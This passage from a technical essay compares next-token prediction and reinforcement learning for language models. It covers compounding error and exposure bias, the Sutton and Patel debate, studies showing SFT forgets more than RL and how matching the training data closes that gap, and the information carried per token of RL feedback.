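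A saved set of the model's own correct rollouts can provide it. Written-out solutions make up 31% of that set (0.18 out of 0.58), so next-token prediction on the set would also shift the model towards them. RL uses a form of teacher forcing in its update too. After sampling a rollout, the trainer feeds it back through the network and computes each token's log-probability given the tokens before it, which the model wrote itself.

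### How errors compound

Robotics researchers met this problem before language models did. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, and its own actions then determine what it encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, measured in situations that the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

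$$T^2\epsilon.$$

The chance of a mistake somewhere in the sequence is at most $T\epsilon$, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. The bound is a worst case, but some problems do show quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

A sequence built from two symbols has this property if each correct symbol depends on the one before, so that a single error makes all later symbols wrong until another error flips them back. With an error rate of $\epsilon=0.01$ per symbol and a length of $T=100$, a model that always receives the correct previous symbol gets one symbol wrong on average, while the same model running on its own output gets about 29 wrong.

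Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation reached, adds those answers to the dataset and retrains. After roughly $uT$ rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\epsilon_N$. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy achieves over all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The improvement therefore requires an expert who can be consulted during training and who could recover from the learner's mistakes. If even the expert can't recover from a mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$.

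DAgger has no reward and trains by ordinary supervised learning. It improves the learner by changing the contexts in the dataset, which supports the view that compounding error is a problem with the data. But nobody could assemble that dataset in advance, because it depends on where the learner goes wrong.

A larger language model can act as the expert, but its predictions may get worse in contexts that it would never have produced. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) used Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers for a 4-billion-parameter student. The student had trained only on the teachers' text, and it diverged further from that text as the reasoning got longer. The teachers' predictions also shifted increasingly when the preceding text came from the student.

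### When longer outputs don't need more demonstrations

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how many demonstrations a learner needs when it minimises log loss, as next-token prediction does. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

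$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. (They give a similar result for infinite sets.) The length $T$ doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof uses whole sequences. Until the learner and the expert first disagree, they take the same actions and face the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. Log loss on complete demonstrations directly limits this chance, and a disagreement reduces the total reward by at most $R$.

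Length can still enter through $R$ or $|\Pi|$. This is how the number of demonstrations needed for a given shortfall in total reward grows with length, according to Foster and colleagues' upper bounds:

| | Total reward at most 1 | Reward up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent expert, same parameters at every step | no growth | $T$ |
| Consistent expert, separate parameters for each step | $T$ | $T^2$ |
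| Random expert, same parameters at every step | no growth | $T^2$ in the worst case |

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and a verifiable reward gives at most 1 for the whole answer, so language models with such rewards belong in the left column, where length doesn't matter. People write different continuations in the same context, so the "expert" in text is random. This slows learning even when length doesn't matter, because halving the shortfall takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that queries the expert online can beat these rates in every case.

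All of this assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly. If the best available policy still errs on a fraction $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of steps, the standard guarantee includes a term $RT\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ that grows with length and doesn't shrink with more data. A language model almost certainly can't reproduce the distribution of all web text exactly, so pretraining may still have compounding error, although the theorem shows that teacher forcing alone isn't enough to cause it.

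Foster and colleagues satisfied this assumption in their experiments by giving the learner the same architecture as the expert. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's did not grow noticeably with episode length. It did grow in a language task, where a transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as length increased. An indirect measure of that complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, also rose.

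They also construct cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length. In one, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to fix at the second step, so DAgger can skip learning the first action. In another, the learner could find out how the expert behaves by visiting a situation that the expert never enters. Demonstrations don't include that situation and DAgger doesn't steer the learner toward it, so the learner has to explore deliberately.

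### Measuring the effect in language models

Researchers call the mismatch between training on true prefixes and running on generated ones exposure bias. *DistillLens* (2026) measures it in a student model that learns from a teacher, using a score that Arora and colleagues introduced in 2022. Let $R(l)$ be the student's total divergence from the teacher over $l$ tokens when the student continues its own text, and $\epsilon(l)$ its average divergence per token on text from the teacher. The excess error is

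$$\frac{R(l)-l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)}\times100\%.$$

If the student diverges by 0.1 per token on the teacher's text, its total over 100 tokens is 10. If its total over 100 tokens of its own text is 13, the excess is 30%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the difference between these two totals for a model that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out answers of more than 100 tokens, and found that the difference grew with length.

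How much this matters varies by task. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) reviews earlier research, which has linked exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation but questioned how large the bias is in open-ended writing. Training on the model's own prefixes can also hurt performance. *S²LMR* (2026) compared the two approaches for a system that retrieves passages in several steps. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.04 at the training length, but the version trained on its own noisy prefixes deteriorated faster on longer inputs.

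*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separated the effect of errors from the effect of length. Each model got a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly every model got the first turn right, but even Qwen3-32B had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

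Even a constant error rate would make long tasks hard. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and no error is corrected, the model has an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, or 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, and counted an answer as correct if it followed from the previous total, right or wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long error-free histories better, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

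Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which RL had trained to reason before answering, did not have this problem even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have trained the models to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or reasoning afresh on each turn may make the earlier answers irrelevant. The second has more support, since the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history also reduced the effect in models without thinking mode. A direct test of RL would compare it with SFT on similar reasoning traces. The task also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to go up by one each turn stayed correct where the running sum had failed.

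### Recognising self-written text

During pretraining, a model gains nothing by distinguishing its own text from other text, because its output never becomes its input. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether later training changes this. The paper measured entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

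Post-trained models also seemed to settle on a topic before they began to write. When asked to think of a food and say why it was interesting, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B chose the same food far more often than the base version did. The chat version's entropy rose when the experimenters started its answer with a different topic.

These findings fit the idea that a model learns differently once its outputs have consequences, but the checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model complicate that idea. The base model didn't react differently to its own text. The difference appeared within the assistant's turns after SFT. Preference tuning extended it to other formats, and RL then widened it. SFT and preference tuning used fixed text, much of it from other models, so the effect doesn't require training on the model's own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which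 training makes the model more confident in assistant replies, so its replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which lowers entropy further.

The blog post *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, from May 2026, draws a stronger conclusion from the same research. It compares pretraining to an experiment by Held and Hein in which one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode through the same scenes in a gondola. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination between sight and movement. The analogy suggests that some things can be learned by acting but not by watching. The Olmo results are evidence against this for self-recognition, but they don't settle whether RL produces a different form of self-recognition.

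### What counts as reinforcement learning

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton, one of the founders of RL, that next-token prediction is "very short-horizon RL", in which the model guesses a token and is then given the correct one. A week later, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025) put it more strongly: "The episode is a token long", with a reward in proportion to how well the model predicted. The comparison works only with the $1/\pi$ reward from the earlier derivation, not with a plain reward for matching the text.

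Sutton rejected the comparison. "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them," he told Patel. He also argued that there is no right thing for a system to say if it has no goal in the external world. Patel answered that predicting the next token is the goal, but accepted that it isn't about the external world. They describe the same training procedure, so no experiment could show which of them is using "RL" or "goal" correctly.

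A stricter usage reserves "RL" for problems with three features: some outputs are better than others, nobody can say even afterwards what a particular output should have been, and so the learner has to explore. Pretraining fails the second condition because the corpus supplies the next token, which settles whether a prediction was correct. Sutton's complaint that text prediction has no ground truth uses the phrase in a different sense, since the corpus doesn't show whether writing the text achieved anything.

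Under the stricter definition, a method's loss also doesn't determine whether it counts as RL. RL with verifiable rewards qualifies because a checker can tell whether a final answer is right without knowing which reasoning should have led to it. So does a procedure that repeatedly samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with next-token prediction. Unlike the short-horizon description, the stricter definition implies that when the right output is unknown, results should depend on what the learner happens to try, and two runs with the same prompts and checker could end up with different solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues observed this in runs that rewarded the answers 1 and 2 equally.

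Sutton also objected that language models are not surprised by a reply in any meaningful sense, because nothing in them changes when the reply differs from what they would have predicted. Patel replied that models do adjust within a conversation, for example when they abandon a failing approach to a mathematics problem. Neither point distinguishes pretraining from RL, since developers usually keep the parameters fixed after training with either method.

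Their disagreement about whether human text is a good starting point does have practical consequences. Patel expects pretraining to make later RL possible, since a model must get some answers right before rewards can teach it anything. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to it and more scalable methods overtake them. Patel's essay compares AlphaGo, which began with human games, with AlphaZero, which began with none. Both became superhuman at Go, and AlphaZero was better but used much more computing. For language models, the evidence so far favours Patel. By 2025, RL on pretrained models had produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel notes that nobody knew how to achieve them with RL from scratch. Sutton considers mathematics a special case, closer to planning than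 to learning how the physical world responds. Patel also thinks a method without human data will probably win eventually, so they disagree mainly about whether the first very capable systems will need that data.

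## Who writes the training text: forgetting and generalisation

In 2025 Chu and colleagues found that models trained with RL performed better than models trained with SFT when the rules or images in arithmetic and navigation tasks changed. Their title, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", became a slogan. But in most such comparisons, people or other models write the SFT answers while the RL model writes its own, so both the loss function and the writer of the training text differ. Later experiments separated the two. Some measured forgetting, which is a decline in abilities that the new training doesn't cover, and others measured how much training on mathematics helps in other subjects.

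### How much each method forgets

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT and RL by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and RL had a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, with one correct answer kept per prompt. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate and other settings, and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on older benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the older benchmarks. SFT models lost more on those benchmarks as they got better at the new task, most sharply when that task was mathematics. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off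 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT answers, and a checker removed the wrong ones. The table gives the two larger models' gain on the trained task and average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss means the other tasks improved.

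| Model and task | SFT, gain / loss | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
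| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On IFEval, SFT also produced larger gains than RL, which may explain some of the extra forgetting. That explanation doesn't fit Qwen's results on Countdown, where SFT and REINFORCE produced about the same gain. Qwen still lost 29 points on other tasks after SFT, but none after REINFORCE.

Some of this "forgetting" is probably a change in how the model replies. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, fell from 41.6% to 0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL on the same task. A model that had only lost some knowledge would still win occasionally, so the score of zero suggests that the Llama model had stopped giving usable chat replies.

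### Ruling out other causes

RL differs from SFT in more than the writer. It often includes a KL penalty, and it usually pushes wrong answers down. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the second difference on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The current model writes | REINFORCE with 0/1 weights | GRPO |
| Other models write | SFT | SimPO |

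SimPO is a preference method that makes correct answers more likely than wrong ones, and here the wrong ones came from another model. It caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while REINFORCE with 0/1 weights caused about as little as GRPO. Negative examples therefore made little difference to forgetting. The comparison between SFT and REINFORCE matters most for the claim about data, because both amount here to next-token prediction on correct answers. They differed in who wrote the text and in whether it was updated as the model changed, and these differences produced most of the gap in forgetting.

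Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, offer a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on seven question-answering datasets in sequence. After the last dataset, the SFT model averaged 54.0% across the seven and had dropped an average of 10.4 points from its best score on each task. The GRPO model averaged 60.0% and had dropped 2.3 points. SFT also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5 to 30.6, whereas the score after GRPO was 48.3. When SFT used all seven datasets at once, the MMLU-Pro score still fell to 33.2.

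GRPO's average barely changed when either the KL penalty (59.5) or the written reasoning (59.4) was removed, although training without the KL penalty was unstable and needed restarts. Lai and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes from selective updates. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose rollouts all get the same score, whereas SFT always pushes the model towards the reference answer, even on questions far beyond its ability.

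Shenfeld and colleagues describe this theory as crediting negative examples, and their four-way test counts against that version. The test is less decisive about selective updates, because REINFORCE with 0/1 weights also skips any prompt on which every rollout fails. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT experiment is more relevant. They had the initial model write five answers to each prompt, then trained it on the correct ones. This dropped every prompt that the model had failed five times, but the model still forgot severely. Lai and colleagues removed prompts without a successful rollout before running GRPO. This discarded about half the data and raised the average loss from 2.3 to 4.5 points, which the theory wouldn't predict.

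The comparison by Lai and colleagues has other weaknesses as evidence about the training method. The SFT learning rate was ten times the RL one. RL also learned much less on some tasks, scoring 41.3% on questions about pathology images, compared with 62.2% for SFT.

Chen and colleagues also tested GRPO without the KL penalty and found a similar trade-off between gain and loss in every case except the Llama models on IFEval. They take REINFORCE's low losses as evidence that GRPO's way of computing advantages isn't responsible.

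### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that self-written text protects against forgetting because training on it moves the model less. Many different policies can solve a new task equally well. RL reweights answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the base model. SFT moves the model towards whichever solution the writer of the training text used.

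They tested this in a setting small enough to train to completion. A three-layer network learned to label both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then trained further on the digits alone. For an image of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, and likewise for odd digits. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02, so it is right 90% of the time. One perfect solution gives each even label 0.2, and another always answers 0. Averaged over the new network's answers, the KL divergence from the old network is

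$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.18}\approx 0.11\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log\frac{1}{0.18}\approx 1.71.$$

RL rewarded any label of the right parity. One set of SFT runs labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another drew labels from 0 and 4 for even digits and from 1 and 5 for odd ones. Across about 500 runs per method, networks from all the methods fell on a single curve when forgetting on the clothing images was plotted against the KL divergence on the digits. That divergence, averaged over the base network's answers, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.71 in the language models. The opposite direction of KL predicted forgetting nearly as well in the toy task (0.93), while measures of how much the weights had changed reached at most 0.58.

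Two further SFT runs suggest that the choice of targets matters more than the method, and that next-token prediction has no inherent disadvantage when its targets are suitable. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled each label from the base network's own probabilities, restricted to labels of the correct parity. SFT on this success-conditioned distribution forgot less than RL. In the second, they used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and the new model matched RL's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

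Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradients converge to the perfect policy closest to the starting one. But the proof assumes that each update completely, or almost completely, refits the model to its own correct answers. Actual RL takes small steps, which lead to a different policy, as in the earlier three-answer example. RL is therefore not generally the method that changes the policy least, which may be why SFT on the ideal labels could beat it.

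*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows how training on correct labels can cause forgetting. Its theory covers a linear classifier with several correct labels in each class. SFT data may use one of them more than the others, as when every even digit is labelled 0. The paper calls this preference "style". Fitting the style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and undo correct predictions that the classifier had already learned. RL gives every correct label the same reward, so with exact gradients and a symmetric starting point it creates no such preference.

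Distance predicts forgetting less reliably in language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. GRPO had low divergence and little forgetting, but divergence often failed to rank the SFT runs by how much they forgot. For example, when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, Self-SFT produced less divergence than SFT on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but caused more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9). *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment that used a different measure of distance. An SFT run and a run that learned from a teacher on the student's own text moved almost exactly the same distance, but SFT kept 83% of the earlier performance and the other run kept 95%.

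The Self-SFT result looks inconsistent with the toy task, where labels from the base network gave the best trade-off. One likely reason is the size of the answer space. A modest sample shows the whole distribution when there are only ten possible labels, but five long answers to a question show almost none of the distribution of possible answers. A model that trains on those five repeatedly can learn their exact wording and drift away from the distribution that produced them. For Llama-3.2-1B on IFEval, Self-SFT trained only on answers the base model had written, yet it ended with a KL divergence of 52.4 from that model, compared with 2.6 for GRPO.

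RL also stops preserving old abilities when the new task is too far from the model's starting point. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model had a separate peak for each, training with reverse KL left the old peak almost intact, while forward KL reduced the model's overlap with the old knowledge by 0.12. When the new task was farther away, reverse KL began to damage the old peak too. The forward-KL runs drew samples only from the new task, so the missing old data may explain part of the lost overlap.

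### Keeping the text up to date

If repeated training on a fixed set of self-written answers causes the forgetting, replacing the answers regularly should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with Iterative-SFT, in which the model writes new answers at the start of each epoch and the researchers again keep the correct ones. On IFEval and MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way reached accuracy similar to or higher than with ordinary SFT, and forgot little or no more than with GRPO. The training used the usual cross-entropy loss on text up to an epoch old. Models trained with SFT on the rollouts saved from a complete GRPO run also forgot only slightly more than those trained with GRPO, and improved slightly less.

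*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same idea to old tasks. Before each new task, the latest checkpoint answers a few earlier prompts, a reward function selects the good answers, and these go into the next SFT dataset. This replay reduced forgetting without any change to the loss. The paper attributes the improvement to the fact that the model wrote the answers itself, because low-scoring answers from the model did worse than the original training examples. That comparison shows equally well that the quality of the answers matters.

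### Matching SFT and RL by amount of text

RL also usually trains on more text per prompt than SFT, because it uses several rollouts while an SFT set often has one answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve in other areas, including science, planning and Chinese exams. GRPO, with eight rollouts per prompt, raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other twelve from 33.8 to 43.8.

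The SFT answers came from two models: the stronger Qwen3-14B and the model that the GRPO run had just produced. With one correct answer per prompt, or about 15,000 examples, training on either set brought the mathematics score close to RL's. Both sets helped general reasoning much less, with scores of 34.9 for Qwen3-14B's answers and 38.7 for the GRPO-trained model's. A mixture with 70% of the text from the GRPO-trained model scored highest, at 40.1.

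They then matched the SFT set to what the RL run had used, in three ways:

- One correct answer for each prompt that the RL run had solved at least once gave about 10,000 examples. General reasoning improved despite the smaller dataset, which fits the idea that questions beyond the model's ability can do harm.
- As many correct answers per prompt as RL had found gave about 39,000 examples and brought general reasoning slightly below RL's level.
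- As many answers in total, including wrong ones, gave about 138,000 examples and closed the gap.

At the largest size, SFT on the RL-trained model's text averaged 43.7, and SFT on a mixture with 10% of the text from Qwen3-14B averaged 44.4, compared with 43.8 for RL. The mixture's lead is no larger than its standard error, and each figure comes from a single training run, so it is safest to conclude that SFT matched RL. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL scored 42.5 and the best SFT set, an even mixture of text from the two sources, scored 42.6.

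When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of answers for several epochs, using about as much computing as training on the full set, general reasoning was worse, so extra computing doesn't explain the improvement. They think it came from the variety of the answers. They used Qwen3-32B to sort the solutions into 138 methods and found that larger datasets included more of the rare ones. In a separate test, they removed solutions with rare methods from the training set, and the number of correct MMLU-Pro answers that used such methods fell from 108 to 40.

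Part of the original gap looks like a formatting problem. With one answer per prompt, the model that learned from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would give about 10%. It had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring program could read. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, MMLU-Pro+, account for much of RL's lead. Without them, the general averages for the runs with one answer per prompt become:

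| | All twelve benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT, Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT, RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70:30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the ten remaining benchmarks, the 70:30 mixture was already almost level with RL at about 15,000 examples.

The best SFT data came from a model that RL had already trained, which is a more serious limit. About 71% of the answers in the largest set were wrong, but adding these as ordinary examples to imitate still helped. The model was evidently learning how the RL-trained model reasons, as well as how to solve particular problems. The same quantity of answers from Qwen3-14B helped much less, raising the score to 36.7, about three of the ten points that RL had added. Hou and colleagues therefore show that fixed text can pass on what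 a model learned through RL, but not that anyone could have written equally good text without the RL run.

### Which strategies survive

Hou and colleagues also prove a result for a one-layer transformer that fits the finding about rare methods. In their setup, a transformer trained with RL spreads its probability over all correct methods, while one trained with SFT reliably solves new problems only if they need methods that are common in its training data. But RL in the proof maximises the exact probability of a correct answer, so it doesn't have to find rare methods by sampling.

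*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea using a model that first chooses a solution strategy and then carries it out. Suppose the base model guesses with probability 0.6, uses algebra with probability 0.3 and searches through cases with probability 0.1, and both algebra and search work on the training problem. After RL with a very small KL penalty, the model uses algebra 75% of the time and search 25%. After SFT on a single demonstration, it always uses the demonstrated strategy. If a similar new problem can be solved only by algebra, the RL-trained model chooses the right strategy 75% of the time, while the SFT model always does if its demonstration used algebra and never does otherwise.

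Under the theory, RL can also cause forgetting. If every strategy that works across the training problems fails on a different task, RL suppresses the strategies needed for that task.

RL also reduced the variety of strategies in practice. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B-Base's answers to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics, taking 16 answers per question each time. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to that question. These strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new, since 16 samples easily miss a rare one.

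Their results on other tasks don't fit the slogan neatly. RL used 48,000 mathematics problems, and SFT used 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| | Qwen3-14B: base | SFT | RL | Gemma-3-12B: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
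| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (false statements) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

SFT on the Qwen model beat RL by a wide margin on competition mathematics and generalised better to graduate-level science. RL also caused forgetting, with the model losing eight points on tool use and nearly seven on IFEval. SFT caused far more forgetting overall, although its zeros on HaluEval again suggest a problem with the form of the answers.

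Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two SFT models to who wrote the training text. Qwen3-32B's solutions are probably closer to what Qwen3-14B would write than to what Gemma would, and training on them improved Qwen3-14B on science but made Gemma worse. Only the student differs in this comparison, while the loss and the text stay the same, so it shows that how on-policy a text is for a model is a matter of degree. The comparison between SFT and RL is weaker evidence because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high.

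### How much of the gap the writer explains

Learning rate is the most serious rival explanation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on a stronger teacher's next-token probabilities. The experiments independently varied the learning rate, the direction of KL, and whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. The direction of KL had a clearer effect on task performance and coverage than the choice of writer did, and forward KL worked well with either writer. Student-written text helped the models solve harder Countdown puzzles, but the advantage didn't reliably last after later RL with verifiable rewards.

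This weakens the studies by Lai and Cheng and their colleagues, which gave SFT much higher learning rates than RL, but it is harder to apply to the other results on forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods, and RL still did better. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT, the model forgot less but didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. The distillation experiments may also be a gentler test of training on another writer's text, because a teacher's full set of probabilities shows which other tokens would have been acceptable, while training on a single written answer rewards only that answer's wording.

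On balance, who wrote the training text, and how recently, explains most of the gap in forgetting between SFT and RL. A model trained with cross-entropy on correct answers it wrote recently forgets about as little as one trained with GRPO, but it forgets more when those answers are old. Even with recent answers, cross-entropy training can still do worse than RL on the new task, but that gap has more to do with the feedback on each answer.

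Matching both the source and the amount of training text closed nearly all of the measured gap in generalisation. This supports the empirical version of the claim from the first section, which predicts that matching the data removes the differences in behaviour. But the matching text came from an RL run, and training on the same quantity of answers from a stronger model recovered less than a third of RL's gain.

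## How much feedback each training example carries

In pretraining, the model gets the right answer for every token it predicts. In RL with a verifiable reward, it writes thousands of tokens and then gets one score for all of them. By some calculations, this makes RL extremely inefficient. One explanation for why it still works is that a few bits of information about the right goal help more than many bits about text, which would mean that the objective matters more than the data.

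### Counting bits per token

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes $\log_2 100{,}000$, or 16.6 bits, if all tokens are equally likely, and fewer on average if they aren't. A score of 0 or 1 carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the pass rate. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 0.5. At 0.01 it is only 0.08 bits, because another failure is hardly news.

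In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord divides this information by the number of tokens in a rollout. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so each token provides at most 0.0001 bits. Text also provides less than its maximum. Ord estimates about 11 bits per token for a model that knows only how common each token is, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when context makes much of the text predictable. Those 3 bits are still about 30,000 times the maximum for RL. For agents that write a million tokens per task, the ratio is about 3 million.

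If each of the 768,000 rollouts in Olmo 3's RL run provided one bit of information, RL supplied less than 100 kilobytes in total. Pretraining supplied about 2 terabytes, assuming 3 bits per token.

Dwarkesh Patel's version of the argument adds that the gap depends on how good the model already is. Take a question with a one-token answer:

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a score on one guess |
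|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |

The correct answer is at least as informative as the score, because anyone who sees the answer can work out whether the guess was correct. Patel's conclusion that RL is more informative above a pass rate of 0.5 therefore cannot be right. RL appears more informative in the top row only because that row compares the surprise of one particular answer with an average over both possible scores.

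The lower rows matter more. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute, so a model trained only by RL would spend most of its training at pass rates so low that scores carry almost no information. At a pass rate of 0.00001, it would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of at least one success. This is a good reason to do pretraining first.

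### What the ceilings leave out

John Schulman derives the ceiling for RL in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). A policy-gradient update $G$ is the advantage $A$ multiplied by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The second factor depends only on the model and on text that the model wrote, so it carries no information about the unknown reward function $R$. Therefore

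$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(A),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about another. If every rollout fails, $H(A)$ is zero and the model learns nothing. The bound covers policy gradients with one score per rollout. As Schulman notes, a method that also trained the model to predict its environment could learn much more.

The bound limits what the model can learn about the reward, but not how much its behaviour can change. A model that already knows two ways to solve a problem needs only one bit to find out which one works.

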